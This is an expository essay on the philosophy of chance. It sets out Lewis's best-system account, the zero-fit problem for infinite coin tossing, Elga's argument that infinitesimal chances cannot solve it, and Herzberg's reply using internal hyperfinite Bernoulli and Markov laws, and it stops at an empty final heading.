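# Herzberg's Reply to Elga on Infinitesimal Chances

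## Lewis's account of chance and the problem of zero fit

Chances are objective probabilities, such as the probability that a radium atom will decay within a year. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that the laws and chances of a world are those in the best overall summary of its history. He ranked summaries partly by the probability they assign to the actual history. This ranking fails when history contains infinitely many chance events, because a great many summaries then assign the actual history probability zero. Lewis also held that a possible event with no positive real chance may still have an infinitesimal chance, one greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Adam Elga (2003, published 2004) argued in *Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature* that such chances cannot repair the account. Frederik Herzberg replied in 2007 that they can, provided that the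 probability functions are restricted to the class that mathematicians call internal.

### The best system

Lewis wanted an account of chance that fit a more general thesis, which he called Humean supervenience after David Hume. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, he described the world as "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". On this thesis, worlds like ours cannot differ in any respect without differing in the arrangement of qualities over space and time. Laws of nature are not an addition to this arrangement, so a Humean has to explain how it determines which regularities are laws.

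Lewis's answer is a competition between deductive systems, which are sets of statements closed under logical consequence. A system is simple to the extent that it can be stated briefly, and strong to the extent that it is informative. These virtues can conflict, since a complete list of everything that happens is very strong but too long to be simple. The best system strikes the best balance between them, and its regularities are the laws. However, how briefly a system can be stated depends on the language. Schwarz (2014), in *Best System Approaches to Chance*, gives the example of a theory with 147 unrelated principles. If we could invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where those principles hold, we could shorten the theory to "everything is F". Lewis therefore required the systems to be stated in a common language whose basic terms stand for fundamental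 properties.

Chance was the part of the project where Lewis feared defeat. Some laws concern chances, so if chances were a further feature of the world, the laws would depend on both the mosaic and the chances. Lewis's accounts of counterfactuals and causation rest on laws, so they would depend on both too. Lewis objected to treating chances as basic because chances have to guide belief. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair, for example, should be equally confident of heads and of tails. He could dimly see how facts about frequencies and symmetries might make such confidence reasonable, but not how a basic magnitude separate from the pattern of events could do so. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, presses the same objection against propensity theories, which treat chance as a basic tendency of physical situations. On these theories, two worlds could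 match in every event and still differ in their chances, and it is hard to explain why knowing the chances should guide anyone's expectations.

Lewis's remedy was to let the competition among systems determine laws and chances together. Systems may now assign chances to outcomes. What a system implies about history must be true, but Lewis does not separately require its chance assignments to be true, since that would presuppose the chances that the account is meant to explain. He judges them instead by a third virtue, fit, which is the chance that the system gives to the whole actual course of history. (Systems that assign no chances have perfect fit by stipulation.) The best system balances simplicity, strength and fit, and the actual chances are the ones it assigns.

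Lewis first published this plan in a 1986 postscript, where he expected it to fail. The pattern of events that fixes the chances would itself have some chance of turning out differently, which seemed to conflict with the principle that ties belief to chance. He revised the principle in 1994 and adopted the plan.

### Fit in a finite world

Take a world that consists of 1,000 coin tosses. If heads and tails alternate throughout, a system with that one regularity is simple, strong and perfectly fitting, and the alternation is a law. Suppose instead that 100 tosses land heads and that the heads fall haphazardly among the tails. Any system that specifies the individual outcomes will be very long. A Bernoulli law, which treats the tosses as independent and gives each the same chance x of heads, is short. It gives any particular sequence of 100 heads and 900 tails the chance x¹⁰⁰(1 − x)⁹⁰⁰. For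 two such laws the results are:

- chance-1/10 law: (1/10)¹⁰⁰ × (9/10)⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴¹
- chance-1/2 law: (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁰¹

Both numbers are tiny, as they must be for any long and detailed history, but the first is about 10¹⁶⁰ times the second. The two laws are about equally simple and strong, so the law whose chance matches the frequency is better because it has the better fit. Among all Bernoulli laws, x = 1/10 gives this sequence its highest chance.

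Chances need not equal frequencies, though. With 503 heads in 1,000 tosses, a law with chance 0.503 fits less than 2 per cent better than a law with chance 1/2, which is too small an improvement to justify the less simple number. Bostrom, in *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability*, supposes for illustration that the best system would assign a chance of exactly 1/2 for any frequency between 0.495 and 0.505. A law can also fit better if it doesn't treat events as independent. Schwarz considers ten events with outcomes 0111000011. Independent events with chance 1/2 give this sequence a probability of about 0.001. A law that gives 1 a chance of 2/3 straight after another 1, and 1/3 otherwise, roughly doubles that probability but is less simple.

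Loewer justifies counting fit as a virtue by treating it as a kind of informativeness. Someone who adopts a system's chances as her own degrees of belief will be more confident of what actually happens if the system fits well. A well-fitting system thus gives her more information about history, even though it leaves individual outcomes open.

### Infinitely many tosses

Now let the tosses go on for ever, one for each whole number 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a limiting frequency of heads of 1/10. This means that the proportion of heads in the first n tosses approaches 1/10 as n grows. The chance-1/10 law ought to fit such a history better than the chance-1/2 law. It does not, and the proof takes two lines:

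1. Let E be the whole sequence and Eₙ its first n outcomes. E entails Eₙ, so E has at most the chance of Eₙ, which is at most (9/10)ⁿ on the chance-1/10 law and exactly (1/2)ⁿ on the chance-1/2 law.
2. Both (9/10)ⁿ and (1/2)ⁿ eventually fall below any given positive real number as n grows, so on both laws the chance of E is zero.

The proof does not depend on the frequency of heads. For every x strictly between 0 and 1, the chance-x law gives every infinite sequence chance zero, so a law with a 99.9 per cent chance of heads ties with the other two. This tie is the zero-fit problem. It is odd because, on the finite stretches, the chance-1/10 law's advantage over the chance-1/2 law grows without bound as n increases. The difference between the laws disappears only when a single real number measures fit to the whole infinite history.

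Elga credits the observation to Ned Hall, from whom he learned it in 1996, and to Nick Bostrom, who noted it independently in a 1999 manuscript. Bostrom considers a world with infinitely many chance events, in which every outcome's chance is below 1 by at least some fixed margin. One theory may give each of certain events a 30 per cent chance and another may give each 70 per cent, yet the two will be equal in simplicity, strength and fit. A theory that correctly distinguishes many kinds of event with different chances will do worse than either, because it is less simple. Lewis had conceded that a world has no laws if several systems tie for best. So if our universe contains infinitely many such events, it would have no laws, which Bostrom thinks is plainly wrong.

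Bostrom shows that comparing the infinite products factor by factor breaks the tie only relative to an arbitrary grouping of events. Each 0.7 in the first product is larger than the corresponding 0.3 in the second. But four independent events with chance 0.7 make up one compound event with chance 0.2401, so if the first product is written in these larger units, each of its factors is smaller than 0.3. He also considers letting Lewis rely on an intuitive notion of fit, like the intuitive notions of simplicity and strength, but doubts that anyone has one for infinite worlds.

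The difficulty arises even for a single event. Schwarz points out that if the decay times of radium atoms follow an exponential curve, the probability that a given atom decays at a given exact instant is zero. Lewis was at least partly aware of the general problem. In the 1986 postscript he defined fit for a finite tree of possibilities as the product of the chances along the actual branch. He added that the infinite case would go "likewise, somehow", but left out the details because he expected the plan to fail anyway. Bostrom observes that Lewis revived the definition in 1994 without returning to the infinite case.

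### Lewis on infinitesimal chance

Lewis had already dealt with zero chances in his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), where he assumed that an event with no chance of occurring would not occur. Some philosophers object that events of probability zero happen all the time. A fair spinner has to stop at some exact angle, yet each exact angle has probability zero. Lewis replied that they were making a "rounding error", because the spinner's chance of stopping exactly where it did was infinitesimal, and "infinitesimal chance is still some chance".

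The remark suggests a way to avoid zero fit. If no possible history has chance zero, then no system has zero fit. And since infinitesimals come in different sizes, the fits of two systems may differ even when both are smaller than every positive real number. The proposal requires a regular probability function for each system, meaning one that gives every possible event a probability above zero. No real-valued function can meet this condition for infinitely many tosses. At most two distinct histories can each have a chance of 1/2 or more, at most three a chance of 1/3 or more, and so on. So only countably many histories can have a positive real chance, but there are uncountably many possible sequences of heads and tails.

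It is uncertain how far Lewis meant to use infinitesimals in this way. Schwarz reports that Lewis considered zero fit only a technical problem and pointed to 1969 work by Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg, who constructed a function that gives every point on a circle the same infinitesimal probability. But the paper Schwarz cites for this is from 1980, before the definition of fit was published, and Elga says only that Lewis perhaps had the strategy in mind. Whether or not he did, Elga's theorem counts against the strategy, because regularity places almost no constraint on the infinitesimal chance of an individual history.

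### Hyperreal numbers and hyperfinite sequences

Stating that theorem and Herzberg's answer to it requires a number system that contains infinitesimals. Abraham Robinson supplied one, the hyperreal numbers, when he founded nonstandard analysis in the 1960s. The hyperreals are an ordered field that extends the real numbers, so one can add, multiply, divide and compare them in the usual way. They include infinite numbers, which are larger than every real number, and infinitesimals, which are non-zero but smaller in absolute value than every positive real number. If N is an infinite whole number, 1/N is infinitesimal, 2/N is twice as large, and 1/N² is smaller than 1/N by an infinite factor.

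Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, describes how to build hyperreals from infinite sequences of real numbers. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions. A free ultrafilter determines which sets are large, and these include every set that omits only finitely many positions. On the chance-1/2 law, the chances of the first one, two, three and more outcomes form the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Its ordinary limit is zero, but the hyperreal it represents is a positive infinitesimal. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but cannot give an explicit example, and there is no canonical choice among the resulting systems.

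The transfer principle says that a first-order statement about standard objects, with its quantifiers restricted to definite sets, is true exactly when the corresponding statement about their nonstandard counterparts is true. For example, for every positive real number r there is a whole number n with 1/n < r, so for every positive hyperreal r there is a whole number n, in the extended sense, with 1/n < r. When r is infinitesimal, any such n is infinite.

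A transferred statement about sets covers only internal sets, those that belong to the nonstandard universe, and this limit matters a good deal for the dispute. For example, every non-empty set of ordinary whole numbers has a least member, but transfer extends this only to non-empty internal sets. The set of all infinite whole numbers has no least member, since subtracting 1 from an infinite whole number leaves another infinite one, so it is external. The set of ordinary whole numbers is also external within the larger system. The set {1, 2, …, N} is internal even when N is infinite. Functions, including probability functions, can also be internal or external.

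An internal set such as {1, 2, …, N} is hyperfinite, which means that the transferred rules for finite sets apply to it even though it may have infinitely many members. A hyperfinite sequence of tosses is an internal assignment of heads or tails to each number from 1 to N. It has a last toss, an exact number K of heads and a proportion K/N of heads. There are 2ᴺ such sequences. If they are equally probable, each has probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is infinitesimal but not zero, and the probabilities sum to 1. Herzberg's laws extend this finite-style calculation to tosses with any bias.

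A hyperfinite sequence of N tosses, with N infinite, is longer than the infinite history that raised the problem. It contains a toss for every ordinary whole number, followed by infinitely many more up to the Nth. One can get a hyperfinite sequence from an ordinary infinite one by taking its nonstandard counterpart, which assigns an outcome to every whole number in the extended sense, and cutting it off at any infinite N. If the original sequence has a limiting frequency of heads of 1/10, then for every infinite N the proportion of heads, K/N, in the hyperfinite sequence differs from 1/10 by at most an infinitesimal.

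## Elga's argument that infinitesimal chances do not help

Elga tests the infinitesimal strategy on infinite coin tossing. Write Bₓ for the probability function of the Bernoulli law with chance x of heads. No Bₓ is regular, so some regular function has to stand in for it. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A candidate law must be regular.
2. A regular function can represent the chance-x law if it approximates Bₓ, which means that the two functions never differ by more than an infinitesimal on any event.
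3. Many regular functions approximate each Bₓ, and the chances they give to a single history range over all the infinitesimals.
4. The fit of a law is the chance it gives to a single history, the actual one.
5. So the fit of a chance-x law is no guide to whether x is near the actual frequency of heads.

Lewis more or less supplied the first premise when he held that nothing with zero chance ever happens, and the fourth is his definition. The third is a theorem. The second is a decision about what a regular function must do to count as a chance-x law, and Herzberg later attacked this premise.

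### A simple mixture

A small construction shows how a function can approximate a law closely and still have almost any fit. Suppose that the limiting frequency of heads is 1/10, and call the actual history w. Let D be the function that is certain of w: it gives probability 1 to every event that contains w and 0 to every other event. Choose a positive infinitesimal ε and mix D with the chance-1/2 law:

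Q = (1 − ε)B₁⸝₂ + εD

For any event A, Q(A) differs from B₁⸝₂(A) by ε times D(A) − B₁⸝₂(A). That last difference lies between −1 and 1, so no event's probability moves by more than ε. The chance of heads on the seventh toss, for instance, becomes 1/2 + ε/2 or 1/2 − ε/2, depending on how the seventh toss actually lands. By the second premise Q still counts as a chance-1/2 law. But its fit is

Q({w}) = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε.

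All of this fit comes from the added term, which would add just as much to the fit of a law with a 99 per cent chance of heads. Mixing D into the chance-1/10 law with the smaller weight ε² gives that law a fit of only ε². The law with the wrong chance then fits better by an infinite factor.

The mixture is only an illustration, and it has two defects that Elga's theorem avoids. It is not regular, since Q gives probability zero to every history other than w, and it looks rigged, because someone had to know the actual history to write it down.

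### Corollary 1

The result concerns a set W of possible outcomes (here, whole histories) and an algebra F of subsets of W, the events. Probability functions need only be finitely additive, and nonstandard ones take hyperreal values. Elga's Corollary 1 then reads as follows. For any probability function P on ⟨W, F⟩ such that P({w}) = 0 for all w in W, and for any infinitesimal α, there are regular nonstandard probability functions P⁺ and P⁻ such that:

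1. P⁺ and P⁻ both approximate P.
2. For any w in W, P⁺({w}) > α.
3. For any w in W, P⁻({w}) < α.

Applying this to the chance-1/2 law with α yields a regular version of that law whose fit is above α. Applying it to the chance-1/10 law with α² yields a regular version whose fit is below α². The first fit is therefore more than 1/α times the second, and 1/α is infinite. The inequalities hold for every history at once, so the functions don't have to be chosen to favour the actual one. The first function fits better than the second even if the frequency of heads is exactly 1/10. Swapping the laws reverses the ranking.

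We can also give w any exact value α. If P⁺ gives w more than α and P⁻ gives it less, some weighted average of the two gives it exactly α, and that average is still regular and still approximates P.

The proof adapts a method of the philosopher Vann McGee. It starts from a conditional probability function, C(X, Y), that is defined even when the condition Y has probability zero. To construct this function, Elga well-orders the histories, which means ordering them so that every non-empty set of histories has a first member. When Y has positive probability, C(X, Y) is the usual ratio. When Y has probability zero, C(X, Y) is 1 if X contains the first member of Y and 0 otherwise.

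The next step secures regularity for any finite collection of non-empty events. Start with the probabilities given by P. If some events in the collection get zero, take the probabilities conditional on the union of those events and add them with weight ε. If some events still have zero, repeat the step for them with weight ε², and so on. Each round gives at least one more event a positive value, so the process ends. Finally, divide by the sum of the weights.

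For a collection that contains only two single histories, u and v, with u earlier in the ordering, the chance-1/2 law becomes

P′(A) = (B₁⸝₂(A) + ε[u ∈ A] + ε²[v ∈ A]) / (1 + ε + ε²),

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Both histories now have positive infinitesimal chances, and the chance of u is 1/ε times that of v simply because u comes earlier in an arbitrary order. The size of ε is also free. To get P⁺, Elga chooses an ε large enough that even the highest power needed stays above α, and to get P⁻, an ε smaller than α. A standard existence theorem of nonstandard analysis then turns these functions for finite collections into a single function that satisfies the conditions for all events together.

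### Simplicity, symmetry and the general claim

Fit is only one of Lewis's three virtues, and Elga considers in a footnote whether the regular version of the chance-1/10 law might fit worse than its ill-matched rival but be much simpler. There is no reason to expect this, because the proof that both functions exist is nonconstructive.

That reply is reasonable, since no one can write down either function and compare their lengths. But a function that depends on an arbitrary well-ordering of uncountably many histories may not be expressible in the common language that Lewis requires, and if it isn't, it is doubtful that it belongs in the competition. Excluding such functions would not be enough to help Lewis, because he would still need regular functions that one can state and a reason to think that their fits follow the frequencies.

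Elga concludes that the strategy fails for coin tosses, and that if it fails in so simple a case it is "sure to fail in general". He bases this inference on the only two methods he knew for producing regular nonstandard functions. The first approximates an arbitrary standard function, as above. The second looks for functions that respect the symmetries of a particular space, as Bernstein and Wattenberg did for the circle. Elga sets the second method aside because it covers only very special cases. For example, exchanging heads and tails leaves the chance-1/2 law unchanged but turns the chance-1/10 law into the chance-9/10 law, so a biased coin lacks this symmetry.

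Corollary 1 therefore proves that regularity and approximation together are too weak to make fit informative, but not that every stronger requirement would fail. A third method of construction would reopen the question even for coins.

### Why densities do not help either

Statisticians routinely compare theories that give the observed data probability zero. They use a probability density, a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region. If a radium atom decays at a certain instant, two theories may both give decay at that instant probability zero but assign it different densities. One might therefore define the fit of a law as the density it assigns to the actual history, without using infinitesimals.

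A density makes sense only relative to an underlying measure, which fixes the sizes of the regions over which one integrates. To compare two laws, one has to use the same measure for both. Otherwise one could take each law's own probability function as its measure, and every law would then have density 1 everywhere. Elga proves that no single probability measure μ can serve all the Bernoulli laws:

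1. Suppose that for every x between 0 and 1 there is a density fₓ whose integral over any event A, with respect to μ, equals Bₓ(A).
2. Let Lₓ be the set of histories in which the limiting frequency of heads is x. By the law of large numbers, Bₓ(Lₓ) = 1.
3. An integral over a set of measure zero is zero, so μ(Lₓ) must be positive.
4. No history has two limiting frequencies, so the sets Lₓ are disjoint, and there is one for each of the uncountably many values of x.
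5. But a probability measure can give positive weight to at most countably many disjoint sets, for the same reason that only countably many histories can have a positive real chance.

The contradiction arises only when a single measure has to work for every bias. For the chance-1/10 and chance-1/2 laws alone, the average of their two probability functions would work. On histories with a frequency of 1/10, the first law would then have density 2 and the second density 0, so the first would correctly rank higher. But Lewis's competition includes all systems, and Elga objects to a density account meant to cover them all. Herzberg disputes how much this rules out in practice.

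### Typicality and fit profiles

Elga's own remedy keeps ordinary real-valued probabilities and changes the definition of fit. On Lewis's definition, a law fits a world well if it gives a high enough chance to certain propositions true there, called test propositions. Lewis uses only one test proposition, the complete description of the world's history. This choice causes the zero-fit problem, so Elga looks for a better set of test propositions.

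The set cannot include every proposition. In the usual continuous setting, every world lies in some set of measure zero, so if a typical world had to avoid all such sets, none would be typical (Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild 2026, *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*). Gaifman and Snir (1982) faced the same difficulty with a formal language in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. For them, a world is random, or typical, with respect to a probability function if it satisfies every sentence of probability 1 in a chosen class. Larger classes generally give stricter notions of randomness. They add that the class should not be chosen arbitrarily and should correspond to some natural level of complexity.

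In Elga's version, a world is typical with respect to a function if the function gives a non-zero probability to every test proposition true at that world. The test propositions are those one can express simply in a suitable language. For coin tosses, the language is that of arithmetic with one extra predicate, H(i), for "toss i is heads". One simple proposition is that after some toss x the proportion of heads stays below 0.2. This is true of a history with a limiting frequency of 1/10. The chance-1/10 law gives the proposition probability 1 and the chance-1/2 law gives it probability 0, so the history is not typical with respect to the chance-1/2 law. According to Elga, the histories that are typical with respect to that law have the features one would expect of a fair coin. Half the tosses land heads in the limit, the pattern HTH appears as often as THT, and both features still hold if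 one deletes every odd-numbered toss.

In the 2003 draft, the tests are propositions of the form "there is an x such that for all y …". This set is too narrow, because it omits the proposition that the proportion of heads rises above 0.6 infinitely often, which has the form "for every x there is a y …". The chance-1/2 law gives that proposition probability zero, yet a history can make it true and still pass every test of the first form. Each zero-chance test of that form amounts to a list of claims about all y, and after any finite run of tosses, a few more tosses can permanently refute any one of those claims. One can therefore build a history that refutes them all in turn, with ever longer runs of heads and of tails in between. If the tests include both forms, the limiting frequency of 1/2 follows.

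Lewis needs a ranking of systems, but typicality only sorts worlds into two classes, so Elga compares the systems' fit profiles. A system's fit profile consists of the chances it gives to the true test propositions. One system fits better than another if its chances for these propositions are "predominantly greater". Even a system that gives the whole of history chance zero gives many simple truths a positive chance, so fit profiles can differ between systems that the old measure of fit could not distinguish.

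Elga declines to make "predominantly" precise, but even the coin case shows that some precise rule is needed. When a toss lands tails, the chance-1/10 law gives that outcome a chance of 0.9, compared with 0.5 under the chance-1/2 law. But it gives heads a chance of only 0.1, so the chance-1/2 law does better on infinitely many test propositions. The proposition about the long-run proportion decisively favours the chance-1/10 law, but it cannot separate a chance-0.4 law from a chance-0.5 law, because both give it probability zero. Elga accepts that some systems will be incomparable. Lewis already had to hope that one system would be clearly best however one balanced the virtues, and Elga adds the hope that this system's profile would do well under any reasonable way of comparing profiles.

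Hicks (2016), in *Making Fit Fit*, offers a more definite rule. A system fits well if its chances are close to the truth values of propositions (1 for true, 0 for false), as measured by the sum of the squared differences. For infinite worlds, Hicks suggests using either a finite set of test propositions, like Elga's, or the limit of this sum over an ordered list of events. With a frequency of 1/10, the average squared error per toss is 0.09 for the chance-1/10 law and 0.25 for the chance-1/2 law. Under the second option, both sums therefore grow to infinity and the laws tie again, although the averages rank them correctly.

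Others build typicality into the content of the law. In *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, Barrett and Chen (2023) propose laws that impose frequency and randomness constraints on every physically possible world, and argue that such laws also resolve difficulties in the best-system account. The later paper by Barrett and colleagues uses a standard due to Per Martin-Löf, on which a random sequence belongs to no set of measure zero that one can effectively describe. A history with a frequency of 1/10 then contradicts the chance-1/2 law, so nobody has to measure how badly the law fits. The drawback is that an endless run of heads, which an ordinary law for a fair coin allows with probability zero, becomes physically impossible.

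Schwarz raises a problem for Lewis's definition that also affects Elga's to some extent. A good theory may not assign any probability to the total history, because it specifies only the chances of moving from one state to another. Elga suggests using the chance of the history conditional on its initial state, but Schwarz doubts that this works in general, since it requires the world to have an initial state. Almost two decades after Elga's paper, *Laws of Physics* (2023) still listed the zero-fit problem among the difficulties for the Humean account of chance.

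## Herzberg's internal probability laws and generalized likelihoods

Elga knew two methods for producing regular nonstandard functions, and neither makes fit informative. Herzberg (2007), in *Internal laws of probability, generalized likelihoods and Lewis' infinitesimal chances*, replies that Elga missed what internal probability functions offer. According to Herzberg, they give a satisfactory infinitesimal answer to many zero-fit problems, including the coin tosses and Markov chains, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present state. Herzberg also defends densities, which he thinks can avoid the zero-fit problem for many practically important models.

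The crucial step for the coin tosses is to change the length of the history. In *Fermat, Leibniz, Euler, and the gang*, Bascelli, Bottazzi and colleagues (2014), including Herzberg, write that his solution becomes available once a hyperfinite sequence can represent the infinite run of tosses. One can then calculate chances almost as one would for 1,000 tosses.

### The internal Bernoulli law

Choose an infinite whole number N. The internal Bernoulli law with chance x gives each hyperfinite sequence of N tosses with K heads the probability

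xᴷ(1 − x)ᴺ⁻ᴷ.

This is the formula for finite histories, and its properties carry over by transfer. The probabilities of all 2ᴺ sequences sum to (x + (1 − x))ᴺ = 1. If x lies strictly between 0 and 1, every sequence has a positive probability, so the law is regular on internal events. Given x and N, the formula also determines the chance of each history exactly, whereas under Corollary 1 that chance could be any infinitesimal.

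Now take the hyperfinite version, cut off at N, of the history with a limiting frequency of heads of 1/10. The two laws then compare as follows:

1. The proportion of heads is K/N = 1/10 + δ, where δ is zero or infinitesimal.
2. The fit of the chance-1/10 law divided by the fit of the chance-1/2 law is (1/10)ᴷ(9/10)ᴺ⁻ᴷ / (1/2)ᴺ.
3. The natural logarithm of this ratio, divided by N, is (K/N) ln 0.1 + (1 − K/N) ln 0.9 − ln 0.5.
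4. At K/N = 1/10 this equals about 0.368, and δ changes it by only about −2.2δ, which is infinitesimal.
5. The ratio is therefore e^(cN), where c is infinitely close to that value. Since N is infinite, so is the ratio.

The total exponent cN may differ from 0.368N by an infinite amount, because an infinitesimal times N can be infinite. But it is certainly larger than 0.36N, so the ranking does not change. For 1,000 tosses, the same calculation gives e³⁶⁸, or about 10¹⁶⁰, which is the factor by which the chance-1/10 law had the higher likelihood in the finite world.

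The chance-1/10 law beats every other Bernoulli law with a real-valued chance in the same way. The method also ranks those other laws. For example, the likelihood of the chance-0.4 law is about e^(0.142N) times that of the chance-0.5 law, although Elga's test proposition about the long-run proportion gives both the same score. Bostrom's grouping problem does not arise, because multiplying the chances in blocks of four leaves the product over all N tosses unchanged.

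Infinite ratios make it harder to balance fit against simplicity. The chance-0.503 law fits 503 heads in 1,000 tosses only negligibly better than the chance-1/2 law, but if the limiting frequency is 0.503, it fits better by an infinite factor. That seems right for an endless history, but Lewis would have to explain how any loss of simplicity could outweigh an infinite gain in fit. The question becomes pressing if x may be any hyperreal number. The best-fitting chance is then K/N itself, and if the frequency converges slowly, K/N can fit better than 1/10 by an infinite factor even though the two differ only by an infinitesimal. Lewis could exclude K/N by admitting only chances that can be stated in his common language.

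### Markov chains

For a Markov chain with finitely many states, we count transitions instead of heads. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance of moving from state i to state j, and let nᵢⱼ be the number of times the history does so. Given the initial state, the chance of the history is the product, over all pairs of states i and j, of pᵢⱼ raised to the power nᵢⱼ. By transfer, the formula still holds when the total number of transitions is infinite.

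Suppose that heads and tails are equally frequent in the long run but two thirds of tosses repeat the outcome before them. A law that treats the tosses as independent with chance 1/2 matches the frequency of heads perfectly. A Markov law with a 2/3 chance of repetition matches the transitions as well, and its advantage per toss is

(2/3) ln(2/3) + (1/3) ln(1/3) − ln(1/2) ≈ 0.057.

Over N transitions it fits better by a factor of about e^(0.057N), which is infinite. More generally, if the transition frequencies have limits, the law whose chances equal those limits fits better than any Markov law that differs from it at a state the history visits with positive frequency. The chance of the initial state does not affect this result, because an ordinary positive factor cannot offset an infinite one. A law has zero fit only if it gives chance zero to a transition that actually occurs, and such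 a law should rank lower.

### Mixtures can be internal

Elga's opponents cannot rely on internality alone. Let w now be the hyperfinite history of N tosses. Since w is internal, so is the earlier mixture of a chance-1/2 law with certainty about w,

Q = (1 − ε)B + εD,

where B is the internal chance-1/2 law and ε = 1/N. Q is regular because B is, and it differs from B by at most 1/N on any event. Yet its fit is more than 1/N, while the internal chance-1/10 law has a fit of only about e^(−0.325N). By Elga's standard of approximation Q counts as a chance-1/2 law, and it beats the law with the right frequency by an infinite factor.

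In a related dispute, Alexander Pruss charges that infinitesimal probabilities are underdetermined. Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals*, reply that his rival functions are external. The same reply would not exclude Q.

The requirement that the tosses be exactly independent and have exactly the same bias does exclude Q. Under Q, the bias of each toss depends slightly on how that toss actually lands. The tosses are also slightly correlated, since the chance that two given tosses both land as they do in w exceeds the product of their separate chances by ε(1 − ε)/4. For given x and N, the internal Bernoulli law is the only internal function that meets the requirement.

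The finite case suggests that this requirement is not just tailored to block the mixture. In the world of 1,000 tosses with 100 heads, we can mix the chance-1/2 law with certainty about the actual history, giving the certainty a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. No event's probability changes by more than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, yet the mixture fits about 10⁴¹ times better than the chance-1/10 law. Nobody would conclude from this that a chance of 1/2 fits this world well. The mixture is not a Bernoulli law, and stating it requires listing all the outcomes. Approximation is therefore too weak a standard even without infinitesimals.

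Elga had a reason to settle for approximation, since no Bₓ is regular on the original space of infinite histories. With a hyperfinite number N of tosses, a probability function can be both exact and regular. Herzberg's reply therefore depends on hyperfinite histories and exact independence as well as internality.

The independence must also hold for all N tosses together. For ordinary infinite sequences, mathematicians require only that every finite collection of tosses be independent, but that is not enough here. Suppose we divide the N tosses into blocks of infinite length M and make the tosses fair, except that the last toss in each block must make the block's number of heads even or odd, whichever it is in w. Any ordinary finite collection of tosses is still exactly independent and fair, but each block doubles the chance of w. If there are infinitely many blocks, the fit rises by an infinite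 factor. More elaborate constraints, of the kind used in error-correcting codes, can raise the fit above that of the chance-1/10 law. Transfer gives a reason to require the stronger condition. For every finite n, the Bernoulli law for n tosses treats all n as independent, so its counterpart for N tosses treats all N as independent.

### The choice of N

Each infinite N has its own internal Bernoulli laws, and nothing in Lewis's account selects an N. If the history has a limiting frequency, the choice of N does not affect which law ranks first among those with real-valued chances, but it can affect how ties lower in the ranking are broken. For instance, if the limiting frequency is 1/2, the chance-0.4 and chance-0.6 laws are equally far from it, so which ranks higher depends on whether the first N tosses contain more heads or more tails.

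Histories without a limiting frequency cause more trouble. Suppose the coin lands tails until the proportion of heads falls to 0.2, then heads until it rises to 0.8, then tails again, and so on forever. At some infinite N, the proportion is infinitely close to 0.2, and the likelihood is higher under the chance-0.2 law than under the chance-0.8 law by a factor of about e^(0.83N). At other infinite N, the proportion is infinitely close to 0.8, and the likelihood is higher under the chance-0.8 law by a factor of the same form.

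The arbitrariness arises because constructing the hyperreals from sequences requires a choice of ultrafilter. Let N be the hyperreal represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. By the rule that Bottazzi and Katz give for comparing hyperreals, the chance-0.2 law fits better at N if the set of n at which it is ahead belongs to the ultrafilter. In the swinging history each law is ahead at infinitely many n, so which law fits better depends on the ultrafilter. Bottazzi and Katz point out that a construction by Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah specifies a particular hyperreal field. This answers the complaint that the field is arbitrary, but someone still has to choose N within it.

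The problem is limited, because neither law describes the swinging history well, and that history follows a rule simple enough to be a law itself. A natural remedy is to accept a ranking only if it holds for every infinite N. By transfer, one law fits better than another at every infinite N exactly when it fits better on the first n outcomes for all sufficiently large finite n. The remedy thus gives the right ranking for histories with a limiting frequency and leaves the chance-0.2 and chance-0.8 laws incomparable on the swinging history. It also makes the infinitesimals unnecessary, since one could state the same ranking using only finite stretches of history and real numbers.

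Both versions depend on the order of the tosses. Rearranging a history with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails can give it any limiting frequency. Successive tosses are ordered in time, but infinitely many coins scattered through space may have no natural order.

### The last toss

Unlike the original history, a hyperfinite history has a last toss. Herzberg discusses at length whether nonstandard models are unnatural, and Bottazzi and Katz cite him in support of using hyperreal models on a par with models based on the real numbers. Bascelli and colleagues offer a similar defence, arguing that the real numbers are already an idealisation, since instruments measure only the first digits of a quantity and rational numbers would be enough to record every measurement. They also compare Norbert Wiener's model of Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a fluid), which uses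 real numbers, with Robert Anderson's, which uses hyperreals. They see no reason why someone who bases her expectations on Wiener's model should count as more rational than someone who uses Anderson's.

Bottazzi and Katz apply this reasoning to the tosses themselves. Nobody can toss a coin infinitely often, so numbering the tosses 1, 2, 3, … without end is one idealisation among several. If time ends, as some theories in astrophysics suggest, a model with a last toss may even fit the idea of tossing "for the rest of time" better.

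These are good reasons to allow hyperfinite models in science, where a model only has to represent its target well enough. Lewis needs more than that, because on his account fit helps to determine what the laws are. Elga's example has one toss for each ordinary whole number, so there is no toss N. The event that all the ordinary tosses land as they actually do is external, because defining it requires the set of ordinary whole numbers. The internal law therefore gives it no probability. The Loeb construction, the subject of one of Herzberg's appendices, extends internal laws to many external events by rounding probabilities to the nearest real number. It gives this event probability zero, so the zero-fit problem returns.

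The fit of the hyperfinite history is therefore a substitute for the fit of the original one. The substitute is not arbitrary, because once we have chosen a nonstandard universe and an N, the original history determines all the additional outcomes, and for any ordinary n the internal law gives the first n tosses their usual probabilities. But the model has features that the original lacks. Bascelli and colleagues note that the chance that every toss lands heads is 2⁻ᴺ, while the chance that every toss from the second onwards lands heads is twice as large. In the original, both events consist of an endless run of heads, and one can match their tosses one to one in order, whereas in the hyperfinite model the second run is one toss shorter. Someone who adopts Herzberg's solution has to either revise Lewis's definition of fit or deny that the world contains an endless sequence of the ordinary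 kind.

### Generalized likelihoods

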